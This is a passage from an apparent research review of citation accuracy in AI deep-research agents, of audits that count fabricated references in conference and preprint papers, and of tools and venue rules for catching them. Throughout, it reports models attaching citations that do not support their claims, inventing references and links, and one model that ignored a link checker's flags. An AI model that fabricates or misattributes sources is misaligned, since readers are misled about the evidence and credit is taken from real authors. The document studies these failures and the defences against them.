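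LLM judges also make mistakes when they have the relevant text. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group at PricewaterhouseCoopers, tested eight judges on 624 citations in a report that contained deliberate errors. A human had reviewed the correct answers. The judges caught most of the planted errors but rejected between 18% (GPT-5.4-mini) and 47% (GPT-OSS-120B) of the citations that supported their claims.

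If the judge in the larger benchmark was equally strict and never accepted a bad citation, GPT-5.4's true support rate would be between 58% (0.477 ÷ 0.82) and 90% (0.477 ÷ 0.53). Any bad citations the judge accepted would lower those figures. The range is only illustrative, because the error rates come from one artificial document, but it shows that the published scores are too uncertain to rank models a few points apart.

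But judge error probably doesn't explain the whole problem. Leung and colleagues left about 40% of the claims in their report unedited, yet only 18.4% of all citations were supported according to the human-reviewed labels. Many of the unedited citations must therefore have been bad.

Older benchmarks, several of which Rao and colleagues summarise, also found weak citation support, although their scores vary a lot. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences from AI search engines. The best system scored 65% for citation quality on DRACO, a 2026 benchmark for deep research agents. DeepResearch Bench reported citation accuracy of 78–94%. These benchmarks use different questions and scoring rules, so comparing their scores doesn't show whether models have improved.

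### When the right papers are already there

Poor support might mean that the search found the wrong pages. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (Michaels and Johnson, 2026) removed most of that problem by giving each model ten papers per question, some of them irrelevant. GPT-5.5 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking were good at choosing which papers to cite. The organisers' list of relevant papers included 90% of those GPT-5.5 cited and all of those Claude cited.

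Their sentences still often went beyond those papers. An LLM judge found support in the cited papers for only 42% of GPT-5.5's claims and 53% of Claude's. When the judge could use any of the ten papers, it found support for 56% and 55%. About 14% of GPT-5.5's claims therefore had support only in a paper other than the one it cited, and 44% had no support in any of the ten. Claude rarely cited the wrong paper, but a similar share of its claims, 45%, had no support in any of them.

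Michaels and Johnson conclude that the models wrote much of their answers from memory and then attached relevant citations. Some of those claims may well be true, but a reader who follows the citation will not find the evidence there. The scores come from 47 questions and one judge that nobody had calibrated against human ratings. The prompt also asked the models to combine information across passages, which may have encouraged them to go beyond the text.

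A smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 74% on the same measure when given only the most relevant passages. Its answers were less relevant to the questions, so the larger models' answers may be less well supported because they are more complete.

Amani and colleagues found that in everyday chats with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were supported only by pages that the system had retrieved but never cited. Readers of those claims can't tell where the evidence is. Claims with no support in any retrieved page were less accurate. In ChatGPT's answers, they averaged 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims that the attached citation supported.

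None of these experiments tests GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, so the current generation could do considerably better.

### Which agent introduces the error

Many deep research systems divide the work among several agents, each a language model with its own task. A searcher condenses the pages that a search engine returns, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator combines the notes into the final report. A fact may be rewritten three times before a reader sees it, and its citation can be lost in any of those rewrites.

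In August 2026, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced the errors in three leading open-source systems on 20 questions. They started from each sentence in the final report that lacked adequate support and compared it with what the orchestrator had received. An LLM judge then asked whether:

- the orchestrator's input contained the claim at all;
- the part of the input that contained it had a citation;
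- the orchestrator kept a citation in its own sentence;
- the citations it kept were enough to support the whole sentence.

If the orchestrator passed every test, the software moved back to the agent that had supplied the information and repeated them.

In Nvidia's AI-Q, the strongest of the three, citations supported 58.7% of the claims that needed them. The judge compared claims with the documents the system had retrieved, so the low score does not depend on fetching the pages again. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors. About 31% of all errors were claims with no basis in the agent's input, and most of the rest were lost or incomplete citations. In one case, the orchestrator paraphrased a researcher's note but dropped its citation to Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders.

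The tracing method tends to attribute errors to the orchestrator, because it starts there and stops at the first error it finds. If a researcher distorts a claim and the orchestrator then loses the citation, only the orchestrator's error counts. Hirsch and colleagues also tested random sentences from each agent and found errors in 70.8% of those from AI-Q's researcher, compared with 30.9% of those from its orchestrator. The automated verdicts matched human ones for 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

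Of the other two systems, MS-Agent had support for only 28.5% of its claims, partly because its reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes, which readers can't open. TrajectoryKit, which runs on the small model gpt-oss-20b, had support for 7.1% of its claims. Claims with no basis in the input made up 95% of its errors, and it often attached an invented statistic to a real source.

Errors were much rarer when an agent condensed one document at a time. MS-Agent's single-page summaries had errors in 0.9% of sentences, and AI-Q's single-page extracts had an error rate of 3.8%. When AI-Q summarised all the results of a search together, the rate was 62%. This fits the idea that models confuse sources when they combine them, though the agents also used different underlying models.

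Hirsch and colleagues used this finding to change AI-Q. In one version, they replaced the researchers' notes with the original extracts from the cited pages. In another, they told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. On 50 questions, each change raised the share of supported claims from 64.5% to about 70%, with no clear loss of quality. The standard errors were three to four points, so the true gain could be much smaller. Researchers can try the same approach without modifying the system. They can ask an assistant, one paper at a time, to quote the passage behind each claim, then check the quotation in the paper.

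## Fabricated references in published AI papers

Several groups have searched the reference lists of real papers for fabricated references. Language models' error rates do not measure how many of these reach readers, because authors can check a model's output before submitting a paper. The groups agree that the problem grew sharply in 2025, but their estimates of its size differ more than tenfold.

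### Language-technology conferences

Sakai and colleagues examined all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the main language-technology conferences, including their workshops. The papers contained 741,656 references. Software picked out the references that mentioned one of these conferences or arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science, mathematics and physics, and searched four databases for their titles. It found no match for 4,104 references in 2,950 papers. The team checked these references by hand, stopping at the first fabricated one in each paper.

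The number of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 20 (0.28%) in 2024 to 275 (2.59%) in 2025. During 2025, the share rose from 1.8% at NAACL to 1.9% at ACL and 3.7% at EMNLP. About half of the affected papers at NAACL and ACL were workshop papers. At EMNLP, 105 of the 154 affected papers were in the main conference or its companion volume, so lighter reviewing at workshops cannot explain the rise.

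These counts are lower bounds because the software ignored fabricated journal articles unless the reference mentioned arXiv or a language-technology conference. It also missed most references that gave a real title with invented authors.

In 2026, the organisers of the ACL meeting checked the final versions of accepted papers and found over 100 that cited nonexistent literature. According to ACL, software flagged the references, senior organisers confirmed the flags by hand, and the conference then rejected the papers. Sakai and colleagues had found 86 affected papers at the 2025 meeting, workshops included. The comparison is rough because the two checks used different methods and ACL did not say how many papers it had checked.

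### NeurIPS and ICLR

GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and fabricated references, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists 100 fabricated references that a person confirmed.

The company profits if the problem looks large, but it published every reference on its list with its reasons, so others can check them. Stringhini and Blackburn (2026) did so in *Is This the Real Life?*, using their own free checker. They confirmed 71 of the 100 references. Authors had already corrected another 26 in the published versions, and the checker misread the remaining three. They also found 36 fabricated references in the same papers that were not on the list. The list therefore seems accurate but incomplete.

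GPTZero's page gives the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another, and Ansari uses 53. The page's table lists 51 different titles, which is 1.05% of the papers scanned.

Ansari sorted the 100 references by what was wrong with them:

- 66 matched no real work in any detail.
- 27 mixed real and invented details.
- 4 had a working identifier that led to a different paper.
- 2 contained unfilled placeholders, such as an author called "Firstname Lastname".
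- 1 had a plausible title and named an author who works on that subject.

Ansari also reports that every reference failed in two ways at once, which was inevitable because the method assigned each one a primary and a secondary category.

Ansari found the same fabricated reference in a NeurIPS paper and an older preprint, and suggests that a language model had learned it from the preprint. But the preprint looks like an earlier version of the same paper, since the two have similar titles and both present a method called NFL-BA. If so, the authors probably just carried the reference over.

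Researchers disagree about how much these errors matter. In a statement quoted in the blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), NeurIPS said that even if 1.1% of papers have incorrect references because of language models, "the content of the papers themselves are not necessarily invalidated". For example, an author might have described a real paper to a model and asked it to format the reference. Ansari replies that an author who cites a fabricated reference is claiming evidence that does not exist. Stringhini and Blackburn add that correcting the reference leaves the AI-written claim in the paper.

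Both sides can be right, depending on how the fabricated reference got into the paper. One NeurIPS team told GPTZero which article it had meant to cite. Ansari had used the team's reference as an example of total fabrication, but the intended article was real and had the same first author. In such a case, the claim may have good support. If an author asks a model for a reference to back up a claim, there may never have been any evidence. Readers cannot tell from the reference alone which of these happened.

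GPTZero had earlier scanned 300 of about 20,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, and listed 50 that contained fabricated references. Some of the 50 had average review scores of 8 out of 10, high enough for almost certain acceptance. That rate of one in six is far higher than in any other audit of conference papers. The 300 may not have been typical, because the same rate across all submissions would mean more than 3,000 affected papers, and GPTZero predicted only that it would soon find hundreds. ICLR's organisers later ran their own check, in which at least three people looked at each paper with flagged references. ICLR says the resulting rejections partly explain why it turned away an unusually high share of papers without full review.

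### Errors that are older than ChatGPT

Some untraceable references have nothing to do with language models. Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at four AI conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML, and four security conferences. Software flagged 2,530 references with no close title match, and sixteen assistants spent about a month checking them. More than half were genuine. The team judged 739 to be invalid; 603 were untraceable and 136 had serious metadata errors, usually a wrong title. The invalid references appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the total.

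In each year from 2020 to 2024, between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers had an invalid reference. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, near the end of the third year. One security paper from 2022, for example, cites an article that does not appear in the 2021 conference proceedings given as its source. Authors also copy each other's mistakes. Sixteen papers give the same wrong title for AugMix, a method for making image classifiers more robust. Xu and colleagues traced the error to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that several AI conferences use for peer review.

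The share rose to 1.61% in 2025, from an average of 0.89% over the previous five years. The earlier rate would account for more than half of the 2025 figure, so attributing the whole figure to language models would roughly double their apparent effect.

In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) searched 113,588 references in 5,225 computing education research papers from 2021 to April 2026. They counted a reference as fabricated only if it contained information they could show to be false. After checking 464 candidates by hand, they found 30 fabricated references in 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026.

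At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number of fabricated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers contained at least one. These numbers are small, and one paper at another conference contained 7 of the 30 found in total. They are also lower bounds, because the checkers examined only references that claimed to come from computing-education venues and would have missed an invented NeurIPS paper.

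### An estimate from 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references from papers in many fields. They did not try to decide which individual references were fabricated. Instead, they measured how many were unmatched each month and compared this with the period before people used language models widely:

fabricated share ≈ unmatched share now − unmatched share before 2023

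Suppose 1.0% of references were unmatched in 2022 and 1.4% in 2025. The 1.0% would represent ordinary problems, such as garbled titles and reports that no database covers. The extra 0.4 percentage points would be the estimate of fabrication. (These numbers are invented.)

The audit covered four collections of papers from January 2020 onwards:

| Collection | Papers | References | Estimated fabricated share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
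|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (preprints in social science, law and humanities) | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles, 10% sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The share of unmatched references was stable until late 2022, then rose, most steeply from mid-2024. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. Their arXiv data ended in August, so they extrapolated about a third of the year by assuming the trend continued. The estimate's rough size is plausible, since twelve months at August's level would give about 153,000, but its six-digit precision is not meaningful.

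The total is also weak evidence about AI research, because biomedical journal articles make up almost two-thirds of the August count. (The 8,140 must refer to all of PubMed Central, since a tenth of it would contain fewer than 1,000.) The arXiv figure of 0.39% is more relevant, although it is an average across many subjects. Zhao and colleagues found markedly higher rates in computer science than in most other fields, so the rate for AI papers is probably above 0.39%.

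The method assumes that other causes of unmatched references stayed equally common. If databases had become slower to index new papers, or if authors had begun to cite more obscure material, fabrication would not explain all of the rise. Subfields of arXiv whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing had more unmatched references (r = 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers. Both findings support the explanation that language models are responsible.

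Other features of the method lower the estimate. It checks only titles, so a real title with invented authors passes. It also accepts an untraceable title if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, so a fabricated reference can pass once enough authors have copied it.

The reason the rise steepened in 2024 is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search tools and AI research assistants had begun to generate citations automatically, and Xu and colleagues give a similar explanation for the jump in 2025. Neither group tested its explanation, and growth in the number of authors using ordinary chatbots could produce the same pattern.

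### Why the figures differ

The audits disagree partly because they count different faults. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports that roughly one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 had at least two likely fabricated references. That is about five times the share on GPTZero's list, even though one such reference was enough to put a paper on that list.

Russinovich and colleagues count a reference to a real paper as fabricated if it gets much of the author list wrong, an error that title-based audits miss. They found the same rate, one in twenty papers, at USENIX Security, a leading security conference. That would be about 22 of its 438 papers from 2025. Xu and colleagues, who compared only titles, found invalid references in just 11 USENIX papers over six years. References with real titles but invented authors probably explain much of the gap, although some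 of the cases Russinovich and colleagues call "likely" could be false alarms.

Audits also differ in whether they cover published papers or submissions. Stringhini and Blackburn checked submissions to two conferences whose review they were running. They found fabricated references in 8 of 408 submissions to ACSAC 2025, a security conference, and in 11 of 298 submissions to the January 2026 round of ICWSM, a conference on social media. They also report that USENIX Security rejected 21 of 1,181 submissions (1.8%) for fabricated references in its first round for 2026.

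| Audit | Papers | What counts | Share of papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | Invented or altered details, confirmed by hand | 1.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security conferences, 2025 | Untraceable work or seriously wrong details, after a failed title match | 1.6% |
| Stringhini and Blackburn | Submissions to ACSAC 2025 | No such work, or wrong authors | 2.0% |
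| Denny and colleagues | SIGCSE Technical Symposium 2026 | Details that are provably false | 2.3% |
| Sakai and colleagues | ACL, NAACL and EMNLP 2025 | No such work, or at least two wrong key details, after a failed title match | 2.6% |
| Stringhini and Blackburn | Submissions to ICWSM, January 2026 | No such work, or wrong authors | 3.7% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | At least two references with no such work or largely wrong authors | About 5% |

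All these figures are shares of papers, while the 0.39% for arXiv is a share of references. The affected NeurIPS papers had about 53 references each. If that is typical of the conference, the 100 references on GPTZero's list are about 0.04% of all references in the papers it scanned, a tenth of the arXiv rate. Some of that difference may be real, since arXiv includes many papers that NeurIPS would reject. The rest may arise because GPTZero's list is incomplete or because not all of the excess measured on arXiv is fabrication.

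Estimates for biomedicine differ even more. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, cites a rise from about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. These figures appear to come from Topaz and colleagues' audit in *The Lancet*, which covered 2.5 million biomedical papers and 125 million references. At 50 references per paper, 56.9 per 10,000 papers is about 0.01% of references, compared with Zhao and colleagues' 0.27% for PubMed Central. Both audits show a steep rise, so the increase is much more certain than the actual rate.

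### Why fabricated references cluster

Converting a share of references into a share of papers requires an assumption about how the fabricated ones are spread. Suppose that 0.39% of references are fabricated, and that each of the 40 references in a paper carries this risk independently. The chance that the paper contains at least one is then:

1 − (1 − 0.0039)^40 ≈ 14.5%

The measured rise was much smaller than predicted. On arXiv, the share of papers with at least one but no more than 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points. For a paper with 40 references, that range means one to four unmatched references, so nearly all of the predicted 14.5% should have fallen within it.

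Two factors explain part of the gap. The arXiv papers averaged about 30 references, which lowers the prediction to 11%. Some papers with a fabricated reference would have had an ordinary unmatched one anyway, so they do not add to the number of papers with an unmatched reference.

The rest is most likely due to clustering. References in the same paper share an author, a tool and checking habits, so their risks of being fabricated are not independent. Suppose that in 5% of papers, the authors take 8 of their 40 references from a model without checking, and 39% of those 8 are fabricated. The other papers have no fabricated references. The overall rate is still 0.39%, but only about 4.9% of papers are affected, with about three fabricated references each.

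The 100 references on GPTZero's list were clustered, with 29 papers having two or more and one having 13. If the references had been spread at random across 4,841 papers, about one paper would have had two or more.

The typical affected paper has a few fabricated references among many real ones. Zhao and colleagues describe the contamination as diffuse, meaning that a few papers full of invented references do not account for the rise. The share of arXiv papers with at least half of their references unmatched rose by only 0.1 percentage points.

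Whether a paper contains one fabricated reference or many probably depends on how its authors used a model. Some may ask for a single reference to satisfy a colleague's comment, which would leave only one fabricated reference in the paper. But Stringhini and Blackburn repeatedly saw related-work sections in which every reference in a paragraph was fabricated, presumably because a model had written the paragraph. When they asked two coding agents to write a whole survey, Codex 5.3 fabricated 6 of its 50 references and Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated 3 of its 53. A reader who finds one fabricated reference therefore has good reason to check the others.

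### Who cites them, and who gets the credit

Zhao and colleagues compared researchers whose papers contained fabricated references with others who had published in the same field at the same time. On arXiv, the last author of an affected paper had written 62% fewer papers by 2022 than the comparison group. The gap was similar for bioRxiv, larger for SSRN (73%) and smaller for biomedical journals (27%). Papers by one author or a small team also had higher rates of fabricated references. Inexperienced authors know less of the literature, and small teams have fewer people who might notice a mistake. But Ansari also names well-known institutions, including MIT, Cambridge and Google, among those with affected papers at NeurIPS.

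By 2025, researchers whose papers contained fabricated references had largely caught up with the comparison group in how much they published. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that language models help inexperienced or careless researchers produce more papers. Another explanation is that many people with few papers in 2022 were students, who publish more as their careers advance.

Fabricated references often list authors who don't exist. Their author names were 22% less likely than those in real references to match an existing author. Matched authors tended to be prominent, with 69% more publications and 58% more citations than authors in comparable real references. They were also more likely to have male names, by 6.4 percentage points, although Zhao and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. The bias toward prominent names would be expected if models write the names that occur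 most often in their training text.

Some fabricated references name AI safety researchers as authors. One NeurIPS paper on GPTZero's list cites a nonexistent 2022 article attributed to Chris Olah, Neel Nanda and others, who study the inner workings of language models. It also cites a nonexistent 2023 article attributed to Nanda alone.

When a fabricated reference lists false authors for a real paper, the actual authors lose credit. Denny and colleagues found 30 fabricated references, 17 of which had a real title but at least some invented authors. One gave the correct title, conference and identifier of a paper on AI code generation, but credited it to three prominent scholars who had not written it. Audits that check only titles cannot measure this harm.

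The real references in affected papers also favoured prominent authors more than those in similar papers did. Zhao and colleagues suspect that language models recommended many of these references. If so, most of the shift in credit would come from real references that pass every check. However, inexperienced authors may rely on famous papers even without AI, and the comparison matched papers by date, field and number of references but not by authors' experience.

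### What moderation and peer review catch

Moderators use software to help screen preprints before they appear on arXiv. They do not systematically check reference lists, but they reject many papers with fabricated references, probably because those papers have other faults. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 rejected manuscripts and estimated that the share of fabricated references in them had reached 2.2% by August 2025. But arXiv accepts far more papers than it rejects, so 78.8% of fabricated references were in papers it accepted.

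Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. Editors, reviewers and copy-editors therefore rarely correct the reference list of a paper they accept. The sample includes only preprints that a journal eventually published, so it doesn't measure how many fabricated references journals keep out by rejecting papers. Rates of fabricated references were markedly lower in the most influential tenth of biomedical journals and higher in the least influential tenth, but showed no clear trend in between.

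Conference reviewers seldom look for fabricated references. Of the 30 reviewers who answered a survey by Xu and colleagues, 77% said they did not check references thoroughly and 80% said they had never suspected a fake one. The sample is small and self-selected, but the results at ACL 2026 are consistent with its findings. Reviewers there reported many nonexistent references, and those submissions were no longer under consideration when decisions were made. The organisers still found over 100 affected papers among those that had passed review.

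Fabricated references that aren't caught can start to look real. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries for works that do not seem to exist. Stringhini and Blackburn also found such entries, and report that the papers citing them were AI-generated. A researcher who searches for a fabricated title may therefore find an entry for it and conclude that the paper exists.

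## Checking a reference list, and what venues require

Authors can check a reference list before submitting a paper, and organisers can check it again before publication, using much the same steps. Software can do the early steps quickly, but its mistakes matter more now that conferences reject papers for fabricated references.

### A working procedure

1. Extract the references. Authors can usually work from their own bibliography file. Anyone who starts from a PDF needs software to split the reference list into entries and pick out each title, author list and year. Sakai and colleagues used a program called GROBID, and found that on its own it often missed references when the list ran over several pages. From some papers with 50 references it extracted only about 10. They solved this by having another program, MinerU, isolate the reference list first. A checker cannot flag a reference it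 never extracted, so users should compare the number of entries with the number printed in the paper.
2. Match the titles. The software looks up each title in bibliographic databases. Useful ones for AI papers include arXiv, the ACL Anthology (which holds the main language-technology papers), DBLP (an index of computer science) and OpenAlex (which covers all fields).
3. Compare the metadata. The authors, year, venue and identifier should all belong to the paper with that title. Ansari describes a reference that names nine power-engineering researchers who did publish a paper together in 2020, but gives the wrong title, volume and page numbers. A checker that looked only at authors and year would accept it.
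4. Search by hand for anything unmatched. The quickest route is to follow the link or identifier, then look in the proceedings or journal issue that the reference names, and finally search the web for the title. If the only result is the paper that cites it, Sakai and colleagues count the reference as fabricated.
5. Read the cited passage. Only this step tests citation support, so only this step would expose the overstated claim about Halvorsen and Idowu's monitor.

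Some fabricated references are easy to spot by eye. Sakai and colleagues quote one attributed to "Y. Zhang and Others" with the arXiv number 2402.12345, and another that describes a 2024 preprint as "Anticipated for NeurIPS 2024".

Reading the source can reveal errors that checking links does not. AI agents wrote the records for Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin's survey of research software and supported them with 3,547 pointers to files in the projects. When Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin had each pointer followed, 93% led to a real line of text. They then checked 538 of the most important claims against the projects and papers themselves, without accepting an agent's summary as evidence for its own claims. The sources contradicted none of the 44 claims about what kind of judge a project used, but 10 of the 64 about which design patterns it followed. Only 230 of the pointers were next to the claim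 they supported, so a reader would have to work out which claim each of the others belonged to.

### Matching titles

The title in a reference often differs slightly from the one in a database because of typing errors, hyphens or mistakes in extraction. Checkers therefore measure how similar the two titles are. Sakai and colleagues used this formula:

similarity = 1 − d / max(|s1|, |s2|)

Here |s1| and |s2| are the lengths of the two titles in characters. The edit distance, d, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one title into the other. Identical titles have a similarity of 1. If no title in the databases reached a similarity of 0.9, the software flagged the reference for a person to check.

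For example, the title of Ni and Li's 2024 paper "A systematic evaluation of large language models for natural language generation tasks" has 86 characters. The search engine Semantic Scholar has a record that cuts the title off after "natural", so an author who copies that record cites a 60-character title. The edit distance between the two titles is 26 and the similarity is 1 − 26/86 ≈ 0.70, so the software flags a real paper.

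Sakai and colleagues also found a reference to "Distraction-based attack prompts: An effective jail-breaking method for llms", supposedly from the 2024 ACL conference. This title has 76 characters, so it could pass only if a real title were within about seven edits of it. They found no similar title, so the flag is correct. However, Google Scholar has an entry for this nonexistent paper, and at least two published papers cite it. A checker that relied on Google Scholar would find an identical title, give it a similarity of 1 and accept the reference.

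A fabricated title can also pass because it resembles a real one. If a model changed "generation" to "translation" in Ni and Li's title, the software would accept the altered title, because five edits still leave a similarity of 1 − 5/87 ≈ 0.94.

Naser's score, which also counts authors and year, would do better in both cases. The shortened title with the right authors and year would score 89 out of 100, above Naser's cut-off of 80. The altered title with the right year but invented authors would score 70 and fail.

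### How often a flag is right

Sakai and colleagues' software flagged at least one reference in 2,950 papers, and the team confirmed a fabricated reference in 295 of them. Papers with more flags were much more likely to contain one:

| Flagged references in the paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed fabricated reference | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 76 | 14% |
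| 3 | 91 | 37 | 41% |
| 4 | 28 | 17 | 61% |
| 5–8 | 39 | 32 | 82% |
| 9 or more | 10 | 10 | 100% |

A paper with four flags has more chances for one of them to be right, but that explains only part of the increase. If each flag independently had the 5.45% chance seen in papers with a single flag, a paper with four would have a 20% chance of containing a fabricated reference (1 − 0.9455^4). The measured share was three times as high. Fabricated references tend to cluster in the same papers, while Sakai and colleagues observe that extraction and matching mistakes rarely occur several times in a row.

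They suggest that organisers look closely at papers with three or four flags. A cut-off of four would have reduced the number of papers to check from 2,950 to 77, but found only 59 of the 295 affected papers. A cut-off of two would have left 694 papers to check and found 172 of the affected ones. Organisers can use the number of flags to decide which papers to check first, but if they ignored papers with a single flag, they would miss 42% of the affected papers.

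Many false alarms come from software misreading the PDF. Others come from legitimate choices by authors. For example, ICLR reports that its checker flagged references in which authors had translated a non-English title into English.

Even an accurate checker raises many false alarms, because nearly all references are real. Suppose that 0.4% of references are fabricated, which is close to the estimate for arXiv. Suppose also that a checker flags 95% of fabricated references (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of real ones (its specificity). These two rates are assumptions, not measurements of any particular tool. Out of 100,000 references:

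- 400 are fabricated, and the checker flags 380 of them;
- 99,600 are real, and the checker flags 996 of them.

Only 380 of the 1,376 flags are correct, or about 28%. If a paper has 40 references, all real, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 33%. At a conference the size of ICLR 2026, with 19,525 submissions, about 6,500 papers would have a false alarm even if nobody had fabricated a reference. To keep the share of papers with a false alarm below 5%, the checker would have to pass about 99.9% of real references.

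False alarms were also common in Sakai and colleagues' audit. About 15% of papers with no confirmed fabricated reference had at least one flag, even though the software looked up only some of the references.

Reviewers would have to spend a lot of time on these flags if organisers passed them on. In the February 2025 round of ACL Rolling Review, 30% of the submissions that authors had made public contained a flagged reference. The average reviewer handled 3.9 papers, so each would have received about one flagged paper. (Only 16% of submissions were public, and they may not be typical.)

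A second check can remove most of the false alarms if it makes different mistakes from the first. If a web search cleared nine-tenths of the false alarms in the calculation above and kept all the correct flags, about 79% of the remaining flags would be correct, and people would have 480 references to check instead of 1,376.

### Letting a model check its own links

An assistant can also check links while it writes an answer. Rao and colleagues built urlhealth, an 83-line program that applies their Wayback Machine test to a web address. It labels each link live, dead (the links they call stale), likely hallucinated, or unknown, which includes links to sites that block automated visitors.

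They gave the tool to three models and asked each one 435 questions written by experts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 could use it while they searched and wrote. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to draft its answer first and check the links in a second step, because Google's software did not allow both at once. The share of broken links in the answers fell sharply:

| Model | Without urlhealth | With urlhealth |
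|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The improvement is large, but the final rates are probably too low because they leave out unknown links, which made up 10–20% of the total. When Rao and colleagues tried 600 of these in an automated web browser, 11% were dead, which would add one to two percentage points to each model's rate. In a separate count of every link the models proposed, dead and likely hallucinated links made up 2.4% for GPT-5.1 and less than 1% for each of the other two models.

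Some of the improvement may come from citing fewer sources. GPT-5.1 gave about 11 links per question in this experiment, compared with 46 in Rao and colleagues' larger test without the tool. They did not measure whether the answers left out useful sources.

A weaker model, GPT-5-nano, did much worse with the same tool. In a preliminary experiment, 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still broken. The model ran the check but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged. Forty-eight hallucinated links survived, some after as many as 14 rounds of correction. Developers could avoid relying on the model to remove broken links by having ordinary software remove any link that fails the check.

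### Tests of existence and tests of support

A live link shows only that a page exists. Other tools released in 2025 and 2026 check the reference itself or whether it supports the claim it is cited for. Rao and colleagues summarise how well several of them work.

CiteAudit (Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which verifies scientific references, was 97% accurate on generated test cases but only 90% accurate on real-world ones. That is too low for automatic decisions. If the 90% accuracy applied equally to genuine and fabricated references, and 0.4% of references were fabricated, only about 3.5% of the references it flagged would be fabricated.

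SemanticCite (Haan, 2025) reads the full text of a cited source and classifies how well it supports the claim, with 84% accuracy. At that rate, it would misclassify about six of the citations in a paper with 40. It needs access to the source, which may be behind a paywall. BibAgent (Li and colleagues, 2026) also checks for miscitations, while CheckIfExist (Abbonato, 2026) checks for references to works that do not exist.

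CiteGuard (Choi and colleagues, 2026) scores 68% on citation attribution, close to the human score of 70%, but it gives no warning when a link is fabricated. Users of a support checker should therefore run an existence check first, or the final score may leave out the worst references. Leung and colleagues found that LLM judges also reject many good citations, so a person still has to read the passages on which a paper's argument depends.

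In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, Spinellis (2026) suggests building the existence check into the paper. Many publications have a DOI, a permanent identifier registered with an agency that stores the title, authors and other details. Authors would embed the agency's record for each reference in the PDF, and the conference's software would compare it with the agency's copy, so an invented record would fail immediately. The software would also compare the record with the printed reference, since a model could fetch a correct record and then write a reference that doesn't match it.

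The check would be fast and would show organisers how many references lacked a DOI and needed a manual search. As Spinellis acknowledges, it would not test whether the cited work supports the claim.

### What the venues require

For its 2026 conference, ICLR treated fabricated references as violations of its code of ethics and rejected papers with such references without completing their review. Its software extracted the references from each submission and searched for them in several databases and on the web. Area chairs checked the flagged references, then the programme chairs rechecked all of them, and authors could appeal. ICLR rejected 779 papers (4% of submissions) for breaking rules of all kinds, but did not say how many of those had fabricated references.

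ICLR used separate software to detect AI-written text, but only to choose papers for closer inspection. It said it would act only if an area chair or senior area chair found concrete evidence, such as a false claim or a fabricated reference. If a very poor review contained fabricated references, the conference could also reject the reviewer's own submissions.

The rules for ICLR 2027 are less specific. Under ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, a "substantial falsehood" produced by a language model violates the code of ethics and "might lead to desk rejection" (rejection without full review). The policy does not say whether a single fabricated reference is substantial. Fortune (2026) reports that GPTZero says ICLR has hired it to check future submissions for fabricated references.

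ICLR 2027 requires an AI use statement in which authors must disclose whether a model proposed hypotheses, designed experiments or helped write proofs. ICLR only recommends disclosing the use of a model to find literature, summarise it or format references, so readers may not learn whether a model supplied the references.

ACL 2026 applied its rules at a later stage, rejecting more than 100 papers it had already accepted. It acknowledged that some authors might already have made travel plans. ACL treats a fabricated reference as a breach of publication ethics whether a person or a model invented it. Its executive later decided that the affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process and wait for another review.

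NeurIPS 2026 makes authors responsible for every reference and warns that fabricated references violate its code of conduct, but the warning does not name a penalty. The NeurIPS handbook lists penalties for breaching its code of ethics, which is separate from the code of conduct. These penalties include revoking a paper's publication status, informing the authors' institutions and sharing the authors' names with other conferences. Authors cannot tell from this which penalties, if any, they would face for one fabricated reference.

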